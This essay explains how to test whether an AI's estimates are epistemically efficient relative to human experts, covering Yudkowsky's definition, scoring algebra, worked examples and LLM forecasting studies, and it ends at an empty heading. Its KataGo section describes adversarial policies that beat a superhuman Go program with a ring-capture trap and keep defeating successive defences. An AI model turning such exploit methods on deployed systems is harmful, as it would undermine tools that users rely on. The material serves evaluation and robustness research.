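# Testing whether an AI system is epistemically efficient relative to human experts

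## What epistemic efficiency means

An AI system is *epistemically efficient* relative to a group of people, within a domain, if those people cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that he and others wrote in the mid-2010s. It applies to any system whose estimates people can later check against the facts, such as a model that forecasts elections, a program that reads a scan and gives the probability of a tumour, or a tool that predicts what a bridge will cost. Experts can improve such a system's estimates if they can reliably tell when one will be too high or too low, but otherwise their corrections add only noise.

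Yudkowsky illustrates epistemic efficiency with an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. People can't assume that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms every human at every cognitive task, would know the exact number. But they also shouldn't expect it to overestimate the number by 10%, because it could follow whatever reasoning led them to expect that and lower its estimate before answering.

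His standard is an agent that "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The system can be off by a factor of three about the star and still meet this standard, provided the people in question could not have said whether its answer was too high or too low. Explaining an error afterwards does not count against the system, and neither does predicting one error by luck. A thermometer that always reads a fifth of a degree too warm is very accurate, but it fails the standard for anyone who has noticed the bias.

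### Relative to whom, about what, on what evidence

The definition has blanks in it, and a claim of efficiency means little until someone fills them in.

A claim that an AI system is epistemically efficient must specify the people it is being compared with. A flood model may be efficient relative to residents of a valley but not relative to a hydrologist who has worked there for thirty years. The claim must also specify how much time, help and incentive these people get, since a hydrologist with an afternoon and a spreadsheet will catch errors that she would miss in thirty seconds.

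Efficiency also depends on the domain. A forecaster may be efficient on national elections but predictably wrong on football. To be efficient over a broad domain, a forecaster must be efficient over every part of it that the human experts can identify beforehand. A test that only averages errors over the whole domain can miss predictable errors within its parts, because overestimates in one half can cancel underestimates in the other.

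Yudkowsky writes both of these into the definition ("relative to you", "within a domain"). He leaves the evidence mostly implicit, though he alludes to it when he dismisses supposed secrets for predicting share prices from *public* information. An executive who knows of an unannounced merger can predict her company's share price very well, and nobody thinks this refutes the theory of efficient markets. Similarly, if a physician has examined a patient and the AI has only the laboratory values, her foreseeing the AI's error shows that the examination gave her useful information, but not that the AI reasoned badly from the laboratory values. A hospital may care about either problem, but they need different remedies.

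Yudkowsky uses "efficient" without qualification in one case, for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity across all domains, and he adds that such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent. For any lesser agent, the term needs a comparison group and a domain, much as "taller" needs someone to compare with.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. Yudkowsky pairs it with *instrumental efficiency*, which concerns strategies. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a group of people if it always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy they can think of. His example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If a person can see that plan Y would yield more paperclips than plan X, the maximizer will not choose X unless X has a hidden merit or Y a hidden flaw. A modern chess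 program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary chess player. According to Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, people can no longer detect, without a machine's help, any systematic departure from the winning moves. A system can be epistemically efficient without being instrumentally efficient. For example, a market may price a company's shares efficiently, but nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear plant so well that no engineer could propose a better one.

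### The market analogy, and where it fails

The main precedent for an epistemically efficient estimate is a share price. Yudkowsky appeals to a fairly modest form of the efficient markets hypothesis, limited to short-run prices in heavily traded markets. Under this hypothesis, nobody can repeatedly predict 10% moves over a month in the shares of large American companies in the S&P 500. Prices do move sharply, so the market can be badly wrong, but people cannot reliably predict these moves. When someone earns steady money by selling options with a simple strategy, Yudkowsky suspects a hidden risk that will one day wipe out the gains. He thinks we should be at least as suspicious of a person who claims to outdo an efficient AI as a seasoned believer in efficient markets would be of an uncle who boasts of having foreseen a rise in General Motors.

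Share prices deserve this deference because of how traders set them. *What capitalism is good at* (2018), a page of excerpts from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, describes firms that offer millions of dollars to people with physics doctorates, pay them more if they beat a baseline, and give them computing clusters and vast historical datasets. The traders learn quickly and often whether they were right. A trader who spots a systematic 1% error in a price can profit by buying or selling, and her trade moves the price towards its correct value.

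An AI's estimate does not change just because someone notices an error in it. If a radiologist notices that a program overrates the risk of cancer in patients with old scars, she can disregard the number, but the next patient with a scar will get an inflated estimate too. The developer may eventually retrain the program, but only if someone reports the error and someone else decides it is worth fixing.

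Yudkowsky offers a closer comparison, although he uses it to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when the company fires a chief executive whom many investors had thought a mistake for years. Those investors could trade on what the company was worth under that executive, but they could not profit by correcting the mistake itself, so it persisted. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* likewise describes the share prices of large corporations as efficient but not the corporations themselves, except perhaps a few that run well-subsidized internal prediction markets, where participants bet on future events.

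In a liquid market, the trading mechanism gives some reason to presume that a company's share price is efficient before anyone tests it. An AI's estimates, like the company's own decisions, have no such mechanism behind them, so someone has to measure their efficiency. In one respect, this is easier than testing a market. An error in a fixed model persists, whereas a strategy that beats the market tends to stop working once enough traders use it. A second group of experts can therefore check the first group's discovery on new cases.

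### Why a capable system might have the property anyway

If no trader will correct the AI's errors, the AI has to correct them itself. The argument in the star example applies to any error that people can foresee. A sufficiently capable system can carry out the same reasoning they use, so it will find the error and remove it.

A reader's comment under the Arbital entry presents this as a proof by contradiction. It assumes that an AI never knowingly keeps a bias, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the error left in its own predictions. If humans could predict some error of the superintelligence, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so no such error exists. But a system can be better than humans on average at predicting its own errors and still miss one that a human catches. The proof works only if the system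 misses nothing that humans catch, which is most of what the proof was meant to establish.

Spelled out more carefully, the argument needs the following.

- **The system can run the human's reasoning.** Yudkowsky says as much: if the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that people can entertain and the system cannot, people would out-predict it. The system must also recognize the good reasoning as good. A model that has absorbed one sound correction along with ten plausible wrong ones has access to the sound one only in a weak sense.
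- **The system has the evidence.** It cannot correct for a strike that began after its data ended, or for something a nurse heard in the corridor.
- **The system aims at accuracy.** If its developers trained it to give answers that human raters find plausible, it may go on shading its estimates towards what raters expect, even where its internal workings contain what it would need to do better. A test scores the estimates that come out.

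All of these seem reasonable for the limiting case Yudkowsky had in mind. But each may be false for a particular system on a particular kind of question, even if it holds for the same system in other domains.

### Does the threshold matter?

In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether efficiency deserves the attention it gets, since he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rely on it. He wrote that efficiency relative to some agent roughly means being smarter than that agent in every way, while people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. In his view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when a system goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way. He considered efficiency sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost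 none of them. He added that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and that he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate, at least as a first step.

Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that market prices and superhuman game-playing programs are understandable precedents for it. He argued that the concept also separates important superintelligences from weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as equally serious concerns. It also gives a short answer to claims that a powerful AI will believe or do something for a reason humans can see is bad. He partly conceded the objection, writing that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". But he wrote that an AI that is not efficient in any domain is not relevant, since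 it must not even be able to play superhuman chess.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with *relative ability*, a companion entry on levels of AI skill. In its chronology, chess programs always beat humans by 2006, but human advice could still improve their play until around 2016. For about ten years, then, masters could help programs that were already superhuman. The claim holds if it refers to ordinary players, but it doesn't specify the comparison group.

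Christiano seems to have the better argument about danger. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient but not necessary for abilities such as anticipating any tactic that a human has thought of. A comment under that entry, addressed to Yudkowsky, points out that he often describes safety problems as hard precisely for agents that are *not* yet efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour. But Christiano granted one exception, that efficiency is a fundamental threshold for "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". He set it aside because it was not what people had in mind when they compared AI to corporations. That threshold is what matters to a hospital or a forecasting firm deciding whether to keep paying experts to check an AI's estimates.

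### Notation, and an example

*Y* is the outcome, *p* is the AI's estimate of it, and *h* is the expert's judgement about the same case. The *residual* is the AI's error, *Y* − *p*, which is positive when the AI's estimate is too low. For yes-or-no events, *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and *p* is a probability.

Suppose an AI gives each of twenty flights a 70% chance of leaving on time. The station manager gives ten of them a 90% chance and the other ten, whose crews are changing over, a 50% chance. Nine of the first ten and five of the second ten leave on time.

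| Flights | p | h | On time | Average residual | AI's Brier score | Manager's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten she trusts | 0.7 | 0.9 | 9 | +0.2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Ten she doubts | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| All twenty | 0.7 | – | 14 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The *Brier score* is the average of (Y − p)², the squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The AI is perfectly calibrated, since it said 70% and 70% of the flights left on time. It is still not efficient relative to the manager, who knew which of its estimates were too low and which were too high. (Twenty flights are far too few to rule out luck, so we assume the same frequencies would hold over many more.)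 Her success reflects badly on the AI's reasoning only if the AI also had the crew rosters.

Efficiency requires that E[Y − p | p, h] = 0. That is, among cases with the same AI estimate p and the same expert judgement h, the residuals Y − p average zero. Calibration is the weaker condition E[Y − p | p] = 0, which does not condition on the expert's judgement.

The residual only has to average zero. On any single flight it is either +0.3 or −0.7, so a person who says "too low" every time will be right fourteen times out of twenty without knowing anything about aviation. The less frequent but larger misses cancel out the small wins, much as they do for Yudkowsky's seller of options.

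A practical test can ask the people three questions. One is whether they can predict the sign of the AI's error, meaning they can pick out cases where its probability is too low on average and cases where it is too high. The manager can do this.

Another test is whether people can improve the AI's estimates. If the average residual in a group of cases is r, adding r to each estimate lowers the Brier score by r², which for the manager's flights is 0.2², or 0.04. This is harder than predicting the residual's sign, because people must also judge how far to move the estimates. A correction more than twice the size of the average error makes the score worse. The gain also shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller, so correcting an AI whose estimates average two percentage points too high lowers the score by only 0.0004.

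One test is whether human experts can profit from betting against the AI. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a flight leaves on time, and the AI will buy or sell tickets at 70 cents, its own estimate of their value. The manager buys ten tickets on flights she trusts for $7 and collects $9. She sells ten on flights she doubts for $7 and pays out $5. She ends the day $4 ahead, provided someone will actually trade at the AI's price and fees don't cancel out the gain.

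## Why higher accuracy does not imply unpredictable error

Most comparisons between AI systems and experts measure accuracy by having both judge the same cases and comparing their average error. An AI can be much more accurate by this measure and still make errors that the experts could have corrected.

### The two standards

An AI has *superior accuracy* if its expected squared error is below the expert's:

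E(Y − p)² < E(Y − h)²

Here E stands for the average over all the cases in the domain. Efficiency is a condition on corrections. Let g be any correction that the experts could supply, meaning a number they can work out before the outcome from p, h and whatever else they know about the case. A positive g raises the AI's estimate and a negative g lowers it. The AI is efficient relative to these experts if

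E[(Y − p)·g] = 0 for every such g.

The product (Y − p)·g is positive when the correction g moves p in the direction of Y and negative when it moves p away from Y. If the experts know only p and h, requiring this product to average zero for every g is the same as requiring E[Y − p | p, h] = 0, because g can single out any group of cases that share the same p and h.

To see why the product matters, suppose the experts apply only a fraction t of their correction. The new squared error is

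E(Y − p − tg)² = E(Y − p)² − 2t·E[(Y − p)g] + t²·E[g²].

If E[(Y − p)g] is positive, any small enough positive t lowers the error, because the last term shrinks faster than the middle one as t approaches 0. The best t is E[(Y − p)g] / E[g²]. If E[(Y − p)g] is negative, the best t is also negative, so anyone who notices that the experts' corrections tend to be in the wrong direction can improve the AI's estimates by moving them in the opposite direction. If the average is exactly zero, no multiple of the correction helps.

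An AI system is more accurate than the experts if its errors are smaller than theirs on average, but it is efficient only if no correction the experts can think of would improve its estimates on average. Such corrections include adding the same amount to every estimate, adding it only for patients over eighty, and moving each estimate part of the way towards the expert's own answer.

### An AI nine times as accurate as the expert

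Suppose a hotel wants to forecast how far next week's revenue will differ from normal, in thousands of dollars. The difference is Y = A + B, where A comes from the season and the economy, and B from local weddings and conferences. A and B are independent and have mean zero, with variances of 9 and 1 respectively. The AI knows A exactly and reports A, while the manager knows B exactly and reports B.

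| Forecast | Error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's report, A | B | 1 |
| The manager's report, B | A | 9 |
| The average of the two reports | (A + B)/2 | 2.5 |
| The sum of the two reports | 0 | 0 |

The AI is nine times as accurate as the manager. If both parts follow a bell curve, its forecast is also closer in about four weeks out of five. A hotel that had to choose between them should choose the AI. But the AI's error every week is exactly B, which the manager knows, so adding the two reports removes all the error. In the notation above, taking g = h gives E[(Y − p)g] = E[B²] = 1, but efficiency requires 0.

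A hotel could easily miss this if it averaged the two forecasts. The simple average would be worse than the AI's forecast alone, so the hotel might conclude that the manager has nothing to add. Even the best weighted average, which gives the AI's forecast 90% of the weight, only lowers the error from 1 to 0.9. Her report is very useful for correcting the AI's forecast but adds little as a competing forecast.

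Checking the AI's forecasts against the takings would not reveal the problem either, because the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The errors show a pattern only when compared with the manager's reports.

The chess masters who could still help superhuman programs until around 2016 were in much the same position as this manager. A later section describes a study in which researchers looked for the same pattern among emergency-room physicians. Real experts seldom know exactly the missing part of the answer, and their judgments usually contain a good deal of noise.

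### What efficiency does guarantee

Although superior accuracy does not imply efficiency, efficiency does imply accuracy at least as good as the expert's. The proof for squared error takes a few lines. Write the expert's error as the AI's error plus the disagreement between them:

Y − h = (Y − p) + (p − h)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E(Y − h)² = E(Y − p)² + 2E[(Y − p)(p − h)] + E(p − h)².

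The experts know both p and h, so p − h is one of the corrections they could supply, and efficiency makes the middle term zero. (It is enough that the residual averages zero and is uncorrelated with p − h.) That leaves

E(Y − h)² = E(Y − p)² + E(p − h)².

The last term cannot be negative, so the AI is at least as accurate as the expert, and they tie only if they always agree. An AI that has a higher squared error than an expert is therefore not efficient relative to that expert. For example, the AI is not efficient relative to the station manager, because its Brier score was 0.21 and the manager's was 0.17.

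The same algebra shows why the converse fails. Without assuming efficiency, the AI's lead over the expert is

E(p − h)² + 2E[(Y − p)(p − h)].

The AI is more accurate whenever this sum is positive, so the second term can be well below zero if the first is large enough. At the hotel, the mean squared disagreement is 10 and the second term is −2, so the AI leads by 8. An efficient AI that disagreed with the manager this much would have led by 10.

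Anyone with a set of past cases can make this comparison. If the AI leads by less than the mean squared disagreement, its estimates would improve by moving towards the expert's, and if it leads by more, they would improve by moving away. A lead equal to the mean squared disagreement rules out only improvements from corrections proportional to p − h. The expert might still know that the AI goes wrong on one kind of case.

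The guarantee depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose that 70% of flights leave on time and nobody can tell which ones. An AI that forecasts 70% for each flight is efficient, and its average squared error is 0.21, against 0.30 for an expert who always forecasts 100%. But if we score both by the distance between forecast and outcome, the AI averages 0.42 and the expert 0.30. This measure rewards exaggeration, so the overconfident expert does better. For yes-or-no events, the guarantee holds under any *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score (the squared error used above). Under such a rule, forecasters do best on average by stating their true probabilities.

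### Coin tosses and base rates

A system can be efficient without knowing much. An AI that gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads is efficient relative to anyone who has to answer before the toss, because its residual is always +0.5 or −0.5 and nobody can predict which. Yet it scores no better than someone who knows nothing about coins and answers 50% to everything.

The coin is an extreme case, since there is nothing for anyone to know. More often, an AI passes the efficiency test because the people checking it know very little. The valley residents, for example, can't correct a flood model that a hydrologist could. A report of an efficiency result should therefore include an accuracy score.

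Calibration is even weaker evidence than accuracy that a system's errors are unpredictable. A system that reports the base rate on every case is calibrated, even when people know enough to improve its forecasts. Suppose it rains in a city on 35% of days in the wet half of the year and 5% in the dry half. A program that forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but anyone who knows the season can lower the Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.14 by forecasting 35% in the wet half and 5% in the dry half.

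A developer can require calibration within each season and within many other groups of cases at once, which researchers call *multicalibration*. This removes errors that are predictable from the chosen groups, but not errors that only an expert can predict.

### The weakness in KataGo

An amateur learned to exploit the errors of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the probability of winning, and it searches possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

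In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it led KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captured the ring.

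| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat a version of it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the game records on the project website's *Human games* page. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap himself. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, according to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head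 start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Go moves are strategic choices, so these defeats are primarily evidence about instrumental efficiency. Arbital advises ordinary chess players to trust a modern program's unexpected moves, but the same advice would be wrong for a Go player who knows the ring trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the trap.

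But KataGo's estimates were wrong too. In games it lost to the adversary, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Someone who recognized the trap could have said beforehand that the estimate was much too high. Since KataGo won only 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, an estimate of 99% would have been about 96 points too high on average.

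KataGo's network learns to predict who will win when KataGo plays itself, so 99% may have been a fair forecast of such a game if neither copy would have detected the danger to the ring. It was still a very poor forecast of the game in progress, and a misleading judgement of the position for players who use KataGo to analyse their own games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a post from the research group FAR AI, describes the fault as a systematic misevaluation of groups like this ring. Anyone testing a program like this needs to decide which outcome Y represents before computing a residual.

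A computer search found the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it. FAR AI's program played more than a million games against KataGo, according to TechSpot, which cites the *Financial Times*. Professionals asked in 2021 which way KataGo's estimates were wrong would probably not have mentioned rings, so KataGo would have passed the test on this point. It would have failed the same test with Pelrine after he had studied the adversary's games, and both results would be correct for the people tested.

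A test on ordinary games would probably also have missed the weakness, because these positions rarely arise between human players. Suppose one arose in every 10,000 games and KataGo's estimate was 96 percentage points too high. Correcting that error would lower its overall Brier score by about 0.0001, too little for any test of reasonable size to detect. But a player who knows the trap can create such a position in almost every game.

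### Defences, and the position in 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 network using 32 visits per move. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing a ring.

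The pattern repeated over the following year. *Beyond the Board* (2024), another FAR AI post, describes a new ring attack that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It also describes an unrelated attack that got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search. KataGo's main developer added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

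They tried two more thorough defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final program beat the earlier adversaries almost every time, but the last adversary won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

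The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect that the weakness comes from learning only through games against oneself.

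*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes the two types. On 24 games from the original adversary, the mixed network lowered the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But it was trained on a million human games instead of self-play, and it was tested against the old attack. KataGo's defences also did well against old attacks, but failed once someone trained a new adversary.

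It is unclear whether the trap still works on the newest networks. KataGo's public training run is ongoing and added a large new network in April 2026, two years after the last one that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

People can also beat KataGo by more conventional means if they get a head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two games out of three against it with a two-stone handicap, after months of studying its play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says he won the deciding game through territorial play with little fighting. Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. His win suggests that KataGo is less far ahead than some analysts thought when they proposed a six-stone handicap.

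The match also shows that the choice of Y matters. With the handicap, a computer evaluation gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. Yet many Go experts had said beforehand that even one win in the series would be a success for him. The 99% was presumably his chance if he played as well as a program from then on, and the experts knew that he wouldn't. In the first game, his estimated chance rose above 99% before he made a mistake in one corner and lost. Three games are too few to say how far off the figure was as a forecast of Shin's own results.

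## Asking people to predict the direction of the errors

The most direct way to test efficiency is to show experts the AI's estimates before anyone knows the outcomes, and ask which estimates are too high and which are too low. If the experts predict the direction of the errors better than chance, the AI is not efficient relative to them.

### The protocol

1. The testers freeze one version of the AI, choose the cases and write down what will count as the outcome, Y. The AI gives an estimate p for each case, and nobody changes it afterwards.
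2. An expert looks at each case along with p and answers "too low", "too high" or "no view". If she has a view, she also gives a size, such as "too high by 15 percentage points".
3. When the outcome arrives, the testers compute the residual, Y − p.
4. They write s = +1 for each "too low" and s = −1 for each "too high", and average s·(Y − p) over the cases on which she had a view.

If the AI is efficient relative to this expert, the average will be close to zero however she chooses her answers. A clearly positive average means she can predict the direction of the errors. The station manager, for example, would score 0.2. A clearly negative average also counts against the AI, since people could predict the direction of the errors by reversing her answers.

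The wording of the question matters when the estimates are probabilities. If the AI gives a flight a 70% chance of leaving on time, many people will hear "too high or too low?" as "will it leave on time?" It is safer to ask whether more or fewer than 70 out of 100 such flights would leave on time.

The "no view" option also matters, because forced guesses can make real skill hard to tell from luck. Suppose an expert can spot a 20-point error in one case out of ten and knows nothing about the rest. If she has to answer every time, her guesses on the other nine will lower her average score from 20 points to about 2. Testers who allow "no view" should also report how often she had a view, because an expert who answers only three cases in a thousand may be right about them but help too rarely to justify employing her.

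The sizes need a score of their own. If she says that the estimate should move by g, the squared error falls by

(Y − p)² − (Y − p − g)² = 2g·(Y − p) − g².

She does best on this score by giving her honest guess of the average residual, so the testers can safely base her pay on it. But she can predict the direction of the errors correctly and still fail if the corrections she suggests are more than twice as large as the average error.

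Experts can also state a rule, such as "the AI overrates the risk in patients with old scars", which a second group can check on new cases.

### Why a hit rate misleads

A person can have a high hit rate on probabilities without knowing anything, as with the twenty flights, so counting how often the expert was right is not a good test. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 events a 90% chance and 90 of them happen. A person who always says "too low" is right 90 times but gains nothing overall, because the AI was too low by 0.1 in 90 cases and too high by 0.9 in the other 10, and 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9.

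Suppose a second person says "too high" about 20 of these events and has no view on the others. Of the 20, 14 happen and 6 do not, so she is right only 30% of the time. Yet she has found a large error, because the AI gave each of these events a 90% chance and only 70% happen.

| Answers | Hit rate | Hit rate expected if the AI is right | Average of s·(Y − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too low" on all 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
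| "Too high" on 20 | 30% | 10% | +0.20 |

The last column is always the difference between the two before it. A "too low" is right with probability p if the AI's estimate is correct, and a "too high" with probability 1 − p. Averaging s·(Y − p) therefore amounts to comparing the expert's hit rate with the one that the AI's own probabilities imply. If the 90% had been correct for the second person's events, six or more of the 20 would have failed to happen only about once in ninety tries. (A later section covers how many cases a test needs.)

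A hit rate of 50% is the right benchmark if the AI reports *medians*, values that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If no one can predict the direction of the error, the guess that the AI's estimate is too low should be right half the time, apart from ties, in any group of cases the expert can pick out beforehand.

If the AI reports medians, the average of s·(Y − p) can mislead. Suppose five similar bridges cost $8, $9, $10, $11 and $22 million. The median is $10 million and the mean is $12 million. If the AI estimates $10 million for each, a person who always says "too low" is right twice and wrong twice, but his average is +$2 million because of the $22 million bridge. If the AI estimates $12 million for each, a person who always says "too high" is right four times out of five, but her average is zero. So the testers need to know whether the AI reports means or medians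 before they choose a statistic, and if the developer doesn't say, the test has no clear answer.

### Errors that the estimate itself gives away

Sometimes a person can predict the direction of an error just by looking at the AI's estimate. The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed the standard test for this in 1969. Take a set of past cases and fit the line

Y = a + b·p + error.

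If the AI is efficient, a should be 0 and b should be 1. Subtracting p from both sides gives Y − p = a + (b − 1)·p + error, so with any other values of a and b, anyone could learn to predict part of the residual Y − p from p.

A thermometer that always reads 0.2 degrees too warm has a = −0.2 and b = 1. When b is below 1, the estimates are too spread out, so the high ones tend to be too high and the low ones too low. When b is above 1, they are too bunched together. For example, if an AI gives some events a 40% chance and others a 60% chance, and they happen 30% and 70% of the time respectively, then b = 2 and a = −0.5. It is better to test a and b together than to interpret each alone, because an intercept of −0.5 here doesn't mean that the estimates are 50 points too high.

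Passing this regression, like being well calibrated, is weak evidence of efficiency, because the regression leaves out everything the experts know apart from p. It also can't be run on the station manager's flights, because the AI gave all twenty the same probability.

A straight line can also give values below 0 or above 1. With a = −0.5 and b = 2, a forecast of 80% would become 110%. Researchers who work with probabilities therefore usually fit the line to *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They multiply the log odds by one number, add another, and convert the result back to a probability. This method, called *Platt scaling*, is the most common kind of recalibration. A multiplier above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards it. With a multiplier of √3 (about 1.73) and nothing added, 60% becomes 67% and 90% becomes 98%.

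### Errors that the developer wanted

A developer can deliberately train a system to have a predictable bias. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to forecast how many units of blood it will need each day, and running one unit short costs four times as much as throwing one away. The cheapest policy is to stock an amount that demand exceeds on only one day in five. If the developer trained the AI to minimize this cost, a nurse who says "too high" every day will be right on about four days out of five. Her success doesn't reveal a mistake, because the AI was trained to err on the high side.

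The economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann made this point about human forecasters in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008). Earlier researchers had found that professional forecasts were biased and concluded that the forecasters were irrational. But their tests assumed that forecasters mind errors in both directions equally. Elliott and his co-authors showed that rational forecasters who mind errors in one direction even modestly more could produce the same test results. When they reanalysed survey forecasts of output growth, they found that this asymmetry might explain much of the apparent irrationality.

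The nurse can still test the blood forecast against its actual target. Demand should exceed the forecast on 20% of days, and on 20% of any kind of day she can identify in advance. If demand exceeds the forecast on 40% of holiday weekends, she has found a real error. An accountant who needs the average demand for a budget should correct the forecast regardless of what the developer intended.

This defence works only if the developer can say what the AI was minimizing. Otherwise it could excuse any bias, since almost any constant error looks sensible under some loss function.

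Training that penalizes some errors more heavily than others doesn't always lead to bias, because a proper scoring rule can be uneven in this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training versions of one language model under several proper rules, including a lopsided one called Beta(2, 8). On 965 questions kept out of the training, every trained version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model. So if an AI trained to give probabilities under a proper rule has a predictable bias, its developer can't attribute the bias to the rule.

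### Do language models stay too close to 50%?

Nobody in the studies below ran the full protocol with experts. But several groups have tested the simple prediction that large language models (LLMs) give probabilities too close to 50%. If they do, anyone could predict the direction of the errors by saying that probabilities above 50% are too low and those below 50% are too high.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several copies of an LLM search the news, and a supervising copy reconciles their answers. The researchers say that LLMs hedge, so they might give a forecast of 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They suspect that this comes from training on human ratings.

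An appendix gives two examples from OpenAI's model o3. In one, the model forecast whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. It cited the index's historical record of rising in about 61% of months, started at 62% and trimmed this to 60%. The index did rise, but the cut is hardly evidence of hedging, because 60% is almost exactly the historical rate. In the other, the model forecast whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the month. It calculated a chance of more than 99% that the record would survive a given week, but then cut its forecast for the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. This looks more like hedging, although some extra caution was reasonable because the month included the swimming at the Paris Olympics.

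The scores are better evidence. Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts for each question in a set from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and multiplied the log odds by √3. They took √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to these questions. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076, mostly because of forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

However, the same kind of correction also improved the forecasts of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, so the hedging was not unique to LLMs. The best multiplier was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI.

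One likely cause is averaging. Suppose three analysts each have a different clue that an event will happen, and each gives it a 70% chance. Someone with all three clues would be more confident than that, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. The ten AI forecasts came from separate searches, and the superforecasters' figure was the median of many people, so both combined forecasts would tend to be too close to 50% even if no individual forecaster hedged.

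The forecasting platform Metaculus found a larger gain when it recalibrated the bots in its tournaments from the first half of 2025. Platt scaling lowered their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 (p = 0.00052). This gain shows that the errors were predictable but doesn't show their direction, because Platt scaling can also pull forecasts towards 50% or shift them all up or down.

There is some evidence that bots can also be too confident at the extremes. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the prize-winners who capped their bots' most extreme probabilities tended to score better than the other winners. A bot can have this problem and still hedge too much in the middle of the range. If its 65% forecasts should be higher and its 99% forecasts should be lower, a single multiplier can't correct both errors.

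### What happened in 2026

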